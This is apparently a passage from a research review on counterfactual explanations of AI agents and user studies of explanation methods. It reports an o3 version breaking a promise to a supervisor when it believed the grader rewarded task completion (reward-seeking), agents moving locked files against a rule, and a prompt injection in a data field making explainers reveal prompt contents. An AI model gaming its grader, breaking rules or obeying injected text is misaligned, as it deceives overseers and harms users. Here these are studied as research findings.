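| Sceptical necessary | On the mild day with a climber, any other temperature would have ruled out the mountain. |
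| Global sufficient | Freezing weather and skiing together always rule out the cinema. |
| Sceptical sufficient | On the freezing day with a reader, hot weather would have ruled out the cinema, whatever the activity. |
| Credulous sufficient | On that same day, skiing would have led to the mountain, although on a mild day it leads to the cinema. |

Amgoud and Cooper list nine desirable properties for methods that produce counterfactuals and prove that seven combinations of them are impossible. For example, no method can always give an answer, cite only parts of the actual situation, and guarantee that changing those parts will change the decision. In the example of the freezing day with a reader, the program still chooses the cinema if only the temperature changes to mild, if only the activity changes to climbing, or if both change, to mild and skiing. No part of the situation is a necessary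 reason, so the method must either return nothing or violate one of the other two properties.

Nearly all existing methods produce credulous sufficient reasons. Methods that minimise a distance, such as Wachter's, do this, as do methods that change as few features as possible. They differ mainly in how they rank the candidates. Such a reason always exists unless the user forbids certain changes, but it may stop working if something else changes too.

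At the junction, all four counterfactuals are credulous sufficient reasons, and three of them are also sceptical. For instance, the robot takes the corridor if it is empty, whatever the floor and battery are like. "Dry floor, low battery" is not sceptical, because the robot would go back to taking the detour if a third person walked in. Ignatiev and colleagues make such conditions explicit with a method that lists which features must change, which must stay the same, and which can vary. In their tests on neural networks and tree-based models, these explanations generally needed no more changes than ordinary counterfactuals.

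Amgoud and Cooper suggest that necessary reasons suit people best when they exist, because one short statement covers many possible changes. They base this on research showing that people like concise explanations, but they did not test the five types on users. The robot example gives a reason to doubt their suggestion. If the battery is recorded only as low or adequate, the only necessary reason is the wet floor together with the adequate charge. If both had been different, the robot would have taken the corridor. This reason leaves out the people because "any other number of people" includes three. A manager would probably find it strange to hear about the floor and battery but not the people standing in the way.

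### Using one to guide the other

Attribution can speed up a search for counterfactuals. Fernández-Loría and colleagues mention a strategy of changing the most important features first, which works well even when there are very many features. For the robot, the program would first remove the people from the corridor and run the policy to confirm that the decision changes. The user would then have both a tested change and scores for the other considerations.

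However, the search can miss the same factors that the scores miss. Suppose the manager can't keep people out of the corridor. With a 60% battery in the baseline, the program would try the floor next and find that drying it is not enough. If it then skipped the battery because its score was 0, it would wrongly report that nothing else could have changed the robot's route.

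## Counterfactual explanations of agents built on language models

A search over named features needs a list of them, and an agent built on a language model doesn't have one. Its state is a text, often thousands of words long. The text contains the developer's instructions, the user's request, results from tools (programs the agent can call, such as a web search) and usually some of the agent's written reasoning. The model continues this text one token at a time. When the continuation contains a command, a program runs it and adds the result to the text.

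Suppose a language model dispatches the delivery robot. The cleaners have messaged that they are mopping the corridor, and the model calls tool A, which sends the robot by the detour. Tool B would have sent it through the corridor. A manager may again ask "why not the corridor?", but text is harder to change in a controlled way than three numbers.

One difficulty is that the distance between two texts is a poor measure of how much their meanings differ. "Use the corridor" and "never use the corridor" differ by one word, and two very different paragraphs can give the same instruction. A text can also contain the same fact several times, so changing it in one place may have no effect. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a web agent that chooses from a list of the actions available on a page. When they scrambled the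 model's internal representation of that list, its decision changed only if the list was the sole source of the information. In half of the steps where the agent had chosen an available action, it had used the same value earlier, and it recovered that value from the record of its past actions.

The agent's actions can also vary from run to run. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the program usually draws one according to those probabilities, so the same text can lead to the detour in one run and the corridor in the next. A counterfactual for the robot was either valid or invalid, but for this agent, validity depends on how often it takes the foil.

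Roth, Edwards and colleagues argue in *From Models to Systems* (2026) that agents built on language models need explanations of the whole system, including which tools it used and how their results affected its behaviour. Counterfactuals can provide part of such an explanation, because an experimenter can change a tool's result as easily as they can change an instruction.

### Editing the text and running it again

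The basic procedure is to change one element of the text, run the agent many times on both versions, and compare how often each action occurs. If the dispatcher chooses the detour in 70 of 100 runs with the cleaners' message and in 40 of 100 without it, the message raises the chance of a detour by about 30 percentage points.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CHIVE that automates this procedure. CHIVE collects 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts. A second language model, the investigator, picks out something unexpected in the responses and runs 5 to 15 experiments on it, each with a different edit to the prompt. Another model then judges how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

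In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a random-number function. In 26 of 30 responses, it said the function returned values from 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. After the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in only 1 of 30 responses. The names "upper" and "lower" also produced the mistake, but "multiplier" and "offset" did not, so the model was apparently relying on names that suggest a range instead of working through the arithmetic.

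In another case, a model invented a file name for a tool call. The investigator traced this to an instruction to reply with the required output and "NO other text". Without that instruction, the model pointed out that the file was missing.

Small samples limit what such comparisons can detect. With 30 runs per version, a fall from 70% to 40% has a margin of error of about 24 points, so a difference of 15 points could easily be due to chance. For their test data, Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as effective only if it changed the rate by at least 50 points, and as ineffective if the change was at most 15. They left out edits in between, which would include the dispatcher's 30-point fall.

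### Reusing the sampling noise

Rates describe what an agent tends to do, but the manager asked about one afternoon. If the dispatcher chooses the corridor in a single rerun without the message, the cause could be the missing message or a different random draw. A program can separate these causes by repeating the original random draw in the rerun.

Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, do this with a method of sampling called Gumbel-max. The program draws a random number, the noise, for every option and picks the option with the highest value of

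log(probability) + noise

The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, so each option wins with exactly its own probability. To find the counterfactual, the program keeps the noise but changes the text, which changes the probabilities. Suppose the noise was 0.5 for tool A and 1.0 for tool B, and deleting the message changes A's probability from 0.7 to 0.4 and B's from 0.3 to 0.6.

| Text | Tool A (detour) | Tool B (corridor) | Choice |
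|---|---|---|---|
| Original | log 0.7 + 0.5 = 0.14 | log 0.3 + 1.0 = −0.20 | A |
| Without the message | log 0.4 + 0.5 = −0.42 | log 0.6 + 1.0 = 0.49 | B |

On this run, the dispatcher would have chosen the corridor if the cleaners had not written. If the two noise values were swapped, it would have chosen the detour with or without their message. Without the message, the detour would have scored 0.08 and the corridor −0.01.

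The replay also gives a different answer from a fresh rerun when nobody recorded the noise. Out of 100 runs on the original text, about 30 choose the corridor, and they still choose it after the edit because the edit only makes the corridor more likely. A fresh rerun on the edited text chooses the corridor 60% of the time, so another 30 must come from the 70 runs that chose the detour. Since the dispatcher did choose the detour, the chance that it would have switched is 30 in 70, or 43%. This is the answer to the manager's question about that afternoon, while the 60% is more useful for predicting what will happen tomorrow.

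An agent's choice is only part of what happens, so Farzaneh and colleagues place it in a structural causal model, which writes each variable as a function of its causes and a noise term:

- Action = f(prompt, noise in the choice of action)
- Result = g(action, noise in the environment)
- Report = h(prompt, action, result, noise in the wording)

To work out what would have happened after a different request, the program changes the prompt and keeps the same noise in the action, the wording and the environment. The noise in the action and the wording is known because the computer generated it. The program has to infer the noise in the environment from the recorded action and result. Farzaneh and colleagues do this with a neural network trained on simulator runs to estimate which random conditions would have produced that result.

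The method was tested on an agent that configures a 5G mobile network. An operator might ask for eight users and one way of sharing capacity among them, then wonder how the other way would have performed. In each of 100 test cases, a language model acting as judge compared the true counterfactual report with predicted reports from the replay, a fresh run on the network and a fresh run on the simulator. It picked the replay in 92 cases, the network run in 8 and the simulator run in none. The replay's average error in predicting data speeds was 0.15, against 0.28 for the network run and 0.33 for the simulator run.

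The "network itself" was also a simulation, but a more detailed one, so the researchers could obtain a true counterfactual by rerunning it with the same random seed. With a real network, nobody could check the answer this way. An extension of the method produces a set of reports and guarantees, with a chosen probability, that at least one is close enough to the truth. But calibrating that guarantee requires a collection of known true counterfactuals, which real environments do not supply.

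Reusing noise token by token can also preserve the chosen token instead of its meaning. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. The counterfactual question is what the agent would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the animal. Reusing the noise makes the token "2" more likely again, so the method predicts that the agent would face the lion, even though it was cautious with the bear.

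Their alternative labels each action by its meaning, such as "cautious" or "courageous". The program infers which noise in the labelling would explain the observed label, uses that noise to predict the label in the new situation, and then picks among the actions that fit the predicted label. It needs only samples from the model, not access to its internals. In a test with 250 short biographies, the researchers altered GPT-2-XL, an older language model, to write about women instead of men. The most likely profession changed in 40% of cases with token-level replay and in 4% with their method.

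That comparison favours their method because it was designed to preserve the label that the test measures. The method also leaves the important choice of labels to the user. If the labels for the dispatcher are "cautious" and "fast", the counterfactual will preserve the dispatcher's caution, but if they are "obeys staff" and "ignores staff", the counterfactual may be different.

### Replacing the agent's reasoning

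Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. An experimenter can edit this reasoning too, but its presence complicates every edit to the rest of the text. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, studied both issues using an agent that moves log files into an archive and must never touch a locked file. The text states at the start which files are locked. Later messages report that a file's lock has changed, but not whether the file is now locked, so the agent has to work this out from the history.

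Reasoning first helped the agent follow the rule. One model, Qwen3-8B, broke it in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file when it acted directly, and in about 2% when it reasoned first. To test whether the agent acted on the content of its reasoning, Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. They had the model reason about each version, then swapped the two pieces of reasoning.

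| What the agent had in front of it | Qwen3-8B moved the file (114 pairs) | Qwen3.5-9B moved the file (104 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| File locked, reasoning written for this history | 0 | 0 |
| File locked, reasoning written for the unlocked version | 43 | 41 |
| File unlocked, reasoning written for this history | 45 | 41 |

With the swapped reasoning, the agents moved a locked file almost as often as an unlocked one. When the reasoning stayed fixed, changing the history changed the outcome in at most two pairs.

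Suppose an engineer changes "locked" to "unlocked" in an agent's history, leaves the old reasoning in place, and reruns the agent. The agent will probably act as before, and the engineer may conclude that the lock was irrelevant. If the engineer also deletes the reasoning and lets the model write it again, the lock turns out to matter a great deal. The first experiment measures the effect of the lock with the reasoning held constant, and the second measures its whole effect, which is usually what a "why not" question is about.

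Older notes can cause the same problem. In some histories, the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, but a later message announced a change that locked it. When Qwen3-8B acted without new reasoning, it moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases if its notes were left in the text, but in only 10 if they were removed.

The agents seem to follow the conclusion of the reasoning more than the facts it lists. Changing only the statements about locks in a finished piece of reasoning changed the move in just one pair. On a set of harder cases, giving Qwen3-8B an accurate table of all the locks instead of reasoning reduced its violations from 49% of attempts to 32%, while its own reasoning reduced them to 6%.

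The table makes the result look more general than it is. When the file's lock had changed once since the start, swapping the reasoning still changed what Qwen3-8B did. It moved the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with 4 without the swap. For Qwen3.5-9B, the swap made little difference (12 of 303 pairs, compared with 7). Both models are small and come from one developer, and models do not normally receive someone else's reasoning as their own.

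### Changing what a model believes

Language models can behave identically while pursuing different goals, like the two robots that avoided people for different reasons. This makes a "why not" question hard to answer when the question is about the model's goals. During training, a grader, usually an automated program, scores the model's outputs. A model that does what its developers intend and a model that does whatever earns a high score act alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

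*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by changing what the model believes about the grader. Here, a model "believes" a claim if it answers and acts as if the claim were true. The researchers further train one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader rewards finishing the task and the company's leadership wants honesty. They train a second copy on documents in which the two goals are swapped. The documents never describe how an AI behaves, so the model can't imitate an example.

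Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt would be simpler but may not work, because the stated preferences are false and often implausible, and a model might not believe them. A capable model might also recognise the statement as a test and act accordingly.

Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from one training run that included no safety training. In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish its coding task only by breaking that promise.

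| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. A user who asks why it didn't keep its promise could be told that it usually would have kept the promise if it had believed the grader rewarded honesty.

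Using two altered copies guards against errors that a comparison with the original model would miss. Both sets of documents made the early version break its promise less often than before, probably because all the documents are about honesty. Contrasting the grader's wishes with another party's also matters, because in preliminary experiments with documents about only one party's wishes, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. A change in behaviour therefore didn't show whom the model was trying to please.

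To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known party. The method identified the right party in most tests, though the model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly in three of the four test environments. Another weakness is that training on documents produces a new model, which may differ from the original in more than the intended belief. A result of "no difference" is ambiguous, because the model may not have recalled the documents during the task.

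### Asking the model for its own counterfactual

The easiest way to get a counterfactual explanation from a language model is to ask it what would have changed its decision. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether the answers are true in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. They used three prediction tasks with only two to four features each, such as judging from age and education whether someone earns more than $50,000. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could get a model's prediction for every one and find the smallest change to each case that flipped it. They then asked the model to alter each case so that its prediction would flip, and submitted the altered case in a new conversation.

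On the income data, an average of 97% of the seven models' counterfactuals were valid when the models could make any change, but validity fell to 36% when they had to make the smallest change that would work.

The valid answers from the first version were mostly uninformative because the changes were far too large. When asked what would have made it value a house at over $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 gave the largest house in the data, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, 46% of the time. In the second version, the models tended to change too little. They found the exact smallest change in 15% of cases on average, and no model exceeded 32% on any task. A dispatcher that made the same errors would first say that it would have used the corridor if the corridor had been empty and dry and the battery nearly flat. When asked for a smaller change, it would suggest a dry floor, which would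 not have been enough to change its decision.

The failure persisted across 20 wordings of the question and four ways of measuring distance. Unstable predictions didn't explain it either, since 91% of one model's invalid counterfactuals failed under all 50 phrasings of the prediction task.

A later study, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), used text instead of tables. It had ten models edit film reviews and pairs of sentences to change the models' own classifications. The share of edits that worked rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, saw no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance. The findings are compatible because Kalyvas and colleagues included models with as few as 1 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns), while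 the smallest model of published size in the earlier study had 27 billion. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured how close each edit was to the original text, but they could not check whether a smaller edit would have worked, since nobody can list all possible reviews.

A more convincing explanation can be less accurate. In experiments where a model had to identify the reasons for its classification before editing those parts of the text, its edits were smaller and more closely matched the passages people had marked as important, but fewer of them changed the model's classification.

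Training can improve a model's predictions about itself. Karvonen and colleagues showed models their own earlier responses and trained them to predict whether a particular edit would have changed those responses, using experimental results as the correct answers. The models improved considerably, even on types of prompt that were not in the training data. They became about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had only read the same responses. A model trained on data about a second model also predicted the second model's behaviour as well as the second model predicted its own. The trained models therefore seem to have learned facts about behaviour that any observer could learn, and they showed no sign of special access to their own workings.

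Training models to give explanations in their own words was less successful. Their explanations helped weaker models predict the behaviour but misled stronger ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific counterfactuals that were often wrong.

The tests by Mayne and Kalyvas did not include the strongest models of late 2026, and they involved single classifications, not agents at work. Still, the dispatcher's explanation, "I would have used the corridor if the cleaners had not written", is a prediction that a manager can test by deleting the cleaners' message and running the dispatcher again.

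### When one model explains another

Developers also use language models to explain other kinds of agents. They give the model the agent's state and action and ask for a sentence a person can read. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) tests three such explainers (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini) on an agent that estimates electricity demand in Germany and adjusts generation.

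The researchers first added 600 megawatts to each demand reading for ten steps, which shifted the agent's estimate by up to 490 megawatts. None of the 30 explanations from those steps mentioned anything suspicious. GPT-4o, for instance, explained that the agent had raised generation because demand was above the forecast. This correctly described the agent's reason, since the agent did act on the false reading, but it did not warn the operator that the reading was false. The error was less than 1% of the grid's capacity, and the researchers did not check whether a simple statistical alarm would have caught it.

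Raval and colleagues then selected steps where the agent had moved generation in the wrong direction even though its own planner rated an opposite action as better. Each explainer justified the wrong action in 80% to 95% of 20 cases. These rates depend on the prompt, which asked why the agent chose the action and told the model to focus on practical implications and "not the math". They did not try a neutral question, and their records do not show how they selected the 20 cases. In a third test, instructions hidden in a text field attached to the readings made all three explainers reveal information from their prompts.

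They have not tried a fix yet, but they would first test making the explainer compare the chosen action with the next-best one, which would turn its task into a "why not" question. A comparison would still depend on the quality of the information behind it, such as the simulations that *TalkToAgent* runs.

Tools that read a model's internal activity have not solved this problem either. Karvonen and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether an edit would change another model's behaviour, and it did no better with three such tools than with the text alone. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited element and the behaviour, but hardly ever that one caused the other. One tool's outputs included an explicit statement of cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed behaviour.

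### Mixed edits, lasting actions and the price of reruns

The experiments so far assume that an edit changes one thing. But deleting the cleaners' message removes any mention of the people and the wet floor, along with any sign that staff care where the robot goes. To separate these, the manager could replace the message with "we've finished, but the floor is still wet" or "we're in the corridor, but the floor is dry". Karvonen and colleagues used language models to filter out edits that mixed several changes. They also filtered out behaviours that shifted with any rewording, such as whether a story's heroine was called Sarah or Anna.

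When an agent acts over many steps, changing one thing in a run soon causes other differences. To study why web agents try to use buttons that do not exist, Aghzal and colleagues wanted pairs of runs that differed in only one respect. They took steps where the agent had chosen a real button and removed that button from the list. The agent invented a button in only 38% of cases, and after a single step the two runs had diverged too far to compare. Experimenters can avoid this problem by comparing only the next action, as Mouseli and Moayedi did with saved histories, but they then cannot see where the other choice would have led.

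Some actions, such as sending an email to a customer, can't be undone, so the experimenter can't simply try the alternative. The dispatcher can choose a route a hundred times if a program intercepts the command before the robot moves, but seeing what follows from each choice requires an environment that can be reset. For the airline assistants that Chaduvula and colleagues studied, that would mean restoring the booking database before every run. The agent itself may also have changed since it acted, because companies update the models behind their services without notice, as Raval and colleagues point out.

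Reruns also cost money. A CHIVE investigation costs about $1 to $2 with Claude Opus as the investigator, and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper model. Most of those investigations concern single responses. Repeating an hour-long agent task 30 times for each edit would cost far more. Changing a model's beliefs is even more expensive. For their tests of coding style, Højmark and colleagues trained 36 separate models for each of four versions of o3.

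The number of runs also grows with the number of possible edits. If the dispatcher's text has 40 passages, deleting each in turn with 30 runs takes 1,200 runs. Catching facts that appear in two passages requires deleting each pair as well, which takes another 23,400 runs. An investigator, human or model, can avoid most of these runs by guessing which passages matter, but will then miss any cause outside those passages.

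## What people learn from these explanations in experiments

Researchers test explanations of agents mainly by asking participants to predict the agent's next action, spot a faulty agent, choose the right agent for a job, or rate their own satisfaction and trust.

A good result on one of these measures doesn't guarantee a good result on the others. Suppose a manager hears that the delivery robot would have taken the corridor if it had been empty. She can now predict what it will do in an empty corridor, but she may wrongly expect a detour when one person is standing on a dry floor. If she has to choose between this robot and another, she also needs to know how busy the corridor usually is, which she can't learn from an explanation of the robot. She may still be satisfied because the answer was short and clear. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) note that people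 tend to overestimate how well they understand complex mechanisms, so a high satisfaction rating may be weak evidence of understanding.

Most papers on counterfactual explanations don't test them with users. Warren and colleagues cite a review of 117 papers, of which 21% included any user test and about 7% tested specific properties of the proposed method. More recent figures don't appear to come from a new count. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (2025), Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos still gave 21%, although they counted more than 350 algorithms for generating counterfactuals. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (2026), Röber, Goedhart and colleagues give 7% as the share of papers with any user evaluation, probably confusing it with the share that tested specific properties.

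The main experiments on agents date from 2020 to 2023, so they are earlier evidence. Most of them used games or simulated driving.

### Spotting a faulty agent

Olson and colleagues asked 60 people who were not experts in machine learning to identify which of two Space Invaders agents was faulty. The faulty agent could not see its own ship, because the researchers had masked that part of the screen, but it scored about as well as the normal one. The researchers found this subtle flaw by trial and error, since others were easier to notice. An agent that couldn't see half the screen played only in the other half, and one that couldn't see bullets spent most of its time hiding.

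Participants played the game for five minutes and watched a video of each agent. They then guessed which agent was faulty and whether the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers were what it couldn't see. Next they studied ten counterfactuals for each agent and noted which objects the agent seemed to pay attention to. Finally they saw a chart of their own notes and guessed again. Half of the participants saw counterfactual screens from Olson's generator, and the other half saw the nearest matching screens from the game log.

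| | Generated screens: before | Generated screens: after | Retrieved screens: before | Retrieved screens: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the faulty agent | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Picked the normal agent | 10 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Couldn't tell | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Identified the exact flaw | 0 | 18 | 0 | 5 |

Five people out of 30 is little better than guessing, since someone who chose both the agent and the flaw at random would be right one time in eight. The data do not establish Olson and colleagues' conclusion that a bad explanation is worse than none, because the fall from 19 to 14 could easily be chance (p = 0.14). But several people who saw retrieved screens said the changes confused them.

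The generated screens seem to have worked because the ship never moved in any of the counterfactuals for the blind agent, which revealed its flaw. Some of the retrieved screens hid the flaw because they showed real moments of play with the ship in a new place. People learned about the flaw from the generated screens even though, in the later GANterfactual-RL tests, fewer than a fifth of the screens that Olson's method generated for these two agents were valid counterfactuals.

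The experiment had no group that took the same notes without counterfactuals, so some of the improvement may come from thinking about the agents for longer. Participants also credited the chart and the coloured highlights that marked what had changed. Comparing the two groups avoids most of this problem, but their foils also differed, because the program chose the foil that changed the screen most when generating and the foil with the closest match in the log when retrieving.

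### Recognising a strategy and choosing an agent

Users more often need to know what an agent is trying to do than whether it has a hidden defect. The GANterfactual-RL study tested whether participants could identify the strategies of its three Pac-Man agents. Each agent focused mainly on one kind of object: power pills, blue ghosts (which are worth many points), or the ordinary ghosts it had to avoid. Participants saw five screens from each agent's play, along with the action it took, and picked the objects that mattered most to its strategy. They earned a point for each agent if they picked the right object and no wrong ones.

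The 30 people who saw no counterfactuals scored 0.80 out of 3 on average. The 28 who saw images from Olson's method scored 1.18, and the 23 who saw images from GANterfactual-RL scored 1.65, significantly more than either other group. It is less clear whether Olson's images helped, because the researchers expected them to mislead people and tested only for that.

The researchers excluded people who never looked at a counterfactual. This rule could not exclude anyone from the group that was shown no counterfactuals, so the people left in the two counterfactual groups may have been more attentive. The GANterfactual-RL group also had the most positive attitude towards AI at the start.

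Participants then chose an agent to play on their behalf, once to score as many points as possible and once to survive as long as possible. The counterfactuals made no significant difference here, probably because choosing well requires knowledge of the game as well as an understanding of the three strategies. In Pac-Man, an aggressive agent can eat blue ghosts and outscore the agent that survives longest, but people often assume that the longest survivor will also score the most.

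Better understanding did not make people more satisfied. After the strategy task, people who saw no counterfactuals rated their satisfaction at 3.77 on a five-point scale, significantly higher than the 3.20 from people who saw Olson's images. People who saw GANterfactual-RL's images were no more satisfied than those who saw none. Some participants in both counterfactual groups complained about visual glitches, and comparing two screens takes more effort than looking at one.

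The study of RACCER, which searches a simulator for states the agent can reach, had a similar outcome. It compared 63 people who saw RACCER's counterfactuals with 58 who saw GANterfactual-RL's, in the grid world where an agent has to shoot a dragon. Participants studied ten states for each of two agents, then predicted the agent's action in ten new states without explanations. They were right 76% of the time with RACCER and 71% with GANterfactual-RL. The difference is statistically significant but small, about one extra correct answer in 20.

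One of the two agents walked around walls to keep costs down, and the other chopped through them to save time. After spending the session predicting both agents' moves, participants had to say which agent they would use to keep costs down and which to finish quickly. They answered correctly 53% of the time with RACCER and 59% with GANterfactual-RL, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

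They did rate RACCER's explanations as more useful, detailed and complete, though not as more trustworthy. Every participant in this study saw counterfactuals, so it can't show whether either method is better than just watching the agent. The researchers also showed only realistic counterfactuals, so GANterfactual-RL's users didn't see its worst mistakes.

### Predicting the next move

Predicting an agent's actions doesn't suit every agent as a test of people's understanding, though it seems the most direct one, because agents can succeed in ways that make little sense to a person. Olson and colleagues avoided it because an earlier study had found that people who used explanations to predict actions sometimes did worse than random guessing.

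An experiment on action influence models, which explain an action by following a hand-drawn graph of causes from the action to the agent's goals, tested how well people could predict an agent's behavior. The 120 participants watched five short clips of an agent playing StarCraft II and could ask "why?" or "why not?" about any action. They then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct answer earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1, and a wrong answer earned 0.

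| What participants saw, 30 people each | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| The video only | 8.53 |
| Which variables the action would affect | 8.97 |
| Causal explanation with every small action included | 10.20 |
| Shorter causal explanation | 10.90 |

Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people who saw only the video had learned very little. The shorter causal explanation was significantly better than both the video alone and the list of variables. The more detailed version was not, which suggests the extra steps didn't help. People did slightly worse on clips that required them to combine several explanations than on clips with a familiar chain of causes.

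Participants found the shorter causal explanations more complete and satisfying than the list of variables, but trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants may have come to understand an agent that didn't deserve much trust. The experiment can't isolate the value of contrasts, because participants mixed "why" and "why not" questions freely. Those who asked more questions did not score higher.

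### Working out an agent's priorities

Amitai and colleagues asked participants to rank how much each of three simulated cars valued speed, lane changes and driving in the right-hand lane, a task closer to the goal reading of a "why not" question. Some participants saw COViz videos, some saw a reward decomposition drawn as bars, and some saw both.

In both of their studies, combining the bars with the videos worked best. The bars show directly how much of each reward the car expects, but a bar for "right-hand lane" is abstract until a viewer has seen the car give up speed to stay there. The videos show what the car does but leave the reason unclear, because the car might move right to be in that lane or just to avoid the car in front.

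Combining explanations also helped in an earlier experiment by Anderson and colleagues, which used a simple strategy game. Participants understood the agent significantly better than a group without explanations only when they saw both saliency maps and bars for each type of reward.

Amitai and colleagues chose motorway driving partly because anyone can follow it. Their result may not hold for an agent whose rewards are harder to picture, such as one that adjusts the temperature of a chemical reactor.

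### When the agent gives advice

Silva, Schrum and colleagues reported a larger study in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Their "agent" was an adviser, pictured as a small robot, that suggested answers to multiple-choice questions about imaginary people, so it was not an agent in the sense used here. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so the experiment tested explanation styles, not the methods that generate explanations. Each of the 286 participants saw one of seven styles of explanation or no explanation. The adviser suggested a wrong answer to 5 of the 14 main questions, and its explanation then supported that answer.

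Participants rated how understandable and usable the explanations were in a 30-question survey with a maximum score of 210. Counterfactuals scored 177, feature importance 167, and the adviser without explanations 158. Among these three, only the difference between counterfactuals and no explanation was significant. A table of probabilities for each answer scored lowest of all the styles, at 145.

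None of the explanation styles significantly changed how many questions people answered correctly, how much they trusted the adviser or how often they took its advice. Across all participants, those who rated the explanations higher also tended to trust the adviser more (a correlation of 0.56), but they answered only slightly more questions correctly (0.15), so ratings account for about 2% of the variation in accuracy. A developer who tested only whether users liked the explanations would have chosen counterfactuals and learned almost nothing about whether people made better decisions.

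### Comparisons with attribution

Most of the evidence comparing counterfactuals with feature attribution for agents is indirect. The GANterfactual-RL paper compares its result with those of two earlier studies that used similar tests of how well people understood agents' strategies. People who saw saliency maps earned 37% of the possible points, no better than people who saw the same game states without the maps. People who saw GANterfactual-RL's counterfactuals earned about half, and people who saw reward decomposition earned 60%. These figures give only a rough ranking because the participants and test details differed.

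Most of the direct comparisons involve classifiers and other software that makes a single prediction. Upadhyay and colleagues tested what helps people after a rejection. Their participants acted as career counsellors for students whose internship applications had failed. Each student had zero to five stars in four skills, and each course added one star to a skill. The participants chose up to four courses so that the student would succeed next time, preferably within two semesters, because the student was at risk of eviction.

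The hiring software had no information about the eviction or the timetable. In half the tasks of the main experiment, the student could complete the courses in the counterfactual within two semesters. In the other half, the courses clashed with the timetable, so following the counterfactual took three semesters even though a two-semester solution existed.

Three experiments, with about 100 people in each, compared other explanations with "reason codes", a ranked list of the three most important skills, which is attribution without the numbers. The table counts semesters only for successful applications with a clashing timetable.

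| Explanation | Accepted | Accepted with reason codes | Semesters | Semesters with reason codes | Preferred to reason codes by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% | 77.2% | 2.90 | 2.47 | 74% |
| Attribution bars | 81.0% | 79.2% | 2.62 | 2.52 | 76% |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 72.3% | 2.95 | 2.36 | 75% |

A single counterfactual was no better than the list at getting students accepted, and it made them wait longer when the timetable clashed. Most participants followed it step by step. With reason codes, they more often looked for a compromise, such as skipping the top skill because its course came too late. Bars showing how much each skill mattered were no better than the list, and some people spent a third semester on the top skill because its bar was so long.

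Showing people two counterfactuals raised the acceptance rate by almost 16 percentage points. When one fitted into two semesters, people generally picked it and finished sooner than with reason codes. When neither did, they fell back on a three-semester plan, and some wrote that they had no other choice. A set of counterfactuals therefore helps if it includes one that suits the user, which supports searching for varied sets, as DiCE does.

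Reason codes had one advantage in this experiment. The software used the same four weights for every student, so the ranking of skills was always right. In a neural network, the importance of a feature can change from case to case, so a ranked list may be a worse guide. The researchers also built in the delay by choosing timetables that clashed with the counterfactuals. They present the delay as proof that such harm can occur, not as an estimate of how often it does.

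Participants' preferences conflicted with their results. About three-quarters preferred each alternative over the reason codes. Those who preferred counterfactuals praised them for being specific, but having a specific plan also made it easy to stop looking for a better one.

Röber and colleagues asked whether a range of values would work better than a single point. In the robot's case, an interval counterfactual might be "with a dry floor and a battery anywhere below 20%, I would have taken the corridor". Their 236 participants estimated house prices with an AI's help. Each participant saw either no explanations, feature importance scores from SHAP, point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals throughout. The counterfactuals described changes that would have lowered the price by 50,000 euros.

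When participants could see the AI's prediction and its explanation, those given interval explanations estimated the true price significantly better than those given no explanation. Neither point counterfactuals nor importance scores gave a significant improvement, though the improvement with point counterfactuals was about three-quarters as large as with intervals and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.079). The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, although Röber and colleagues call interval explanations superior.

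The experiment also gives little evidence that people understood the AI. In the next part, participants had to predict the AI's price for new houses without seeing an explanation, and all four groups did about equally well. In the last part, they could either make their own estimate or leave it to the AI. People who had seen intervals chose the AI more often than the group without explanations, but only when they had full information about the house. Their estimates in the first part may therefore have been better because they were more willing to follow the AI, which was usually more accurate than they were. The researchers didn't vary the AI's accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether people would have relied less on an inaccurate one.

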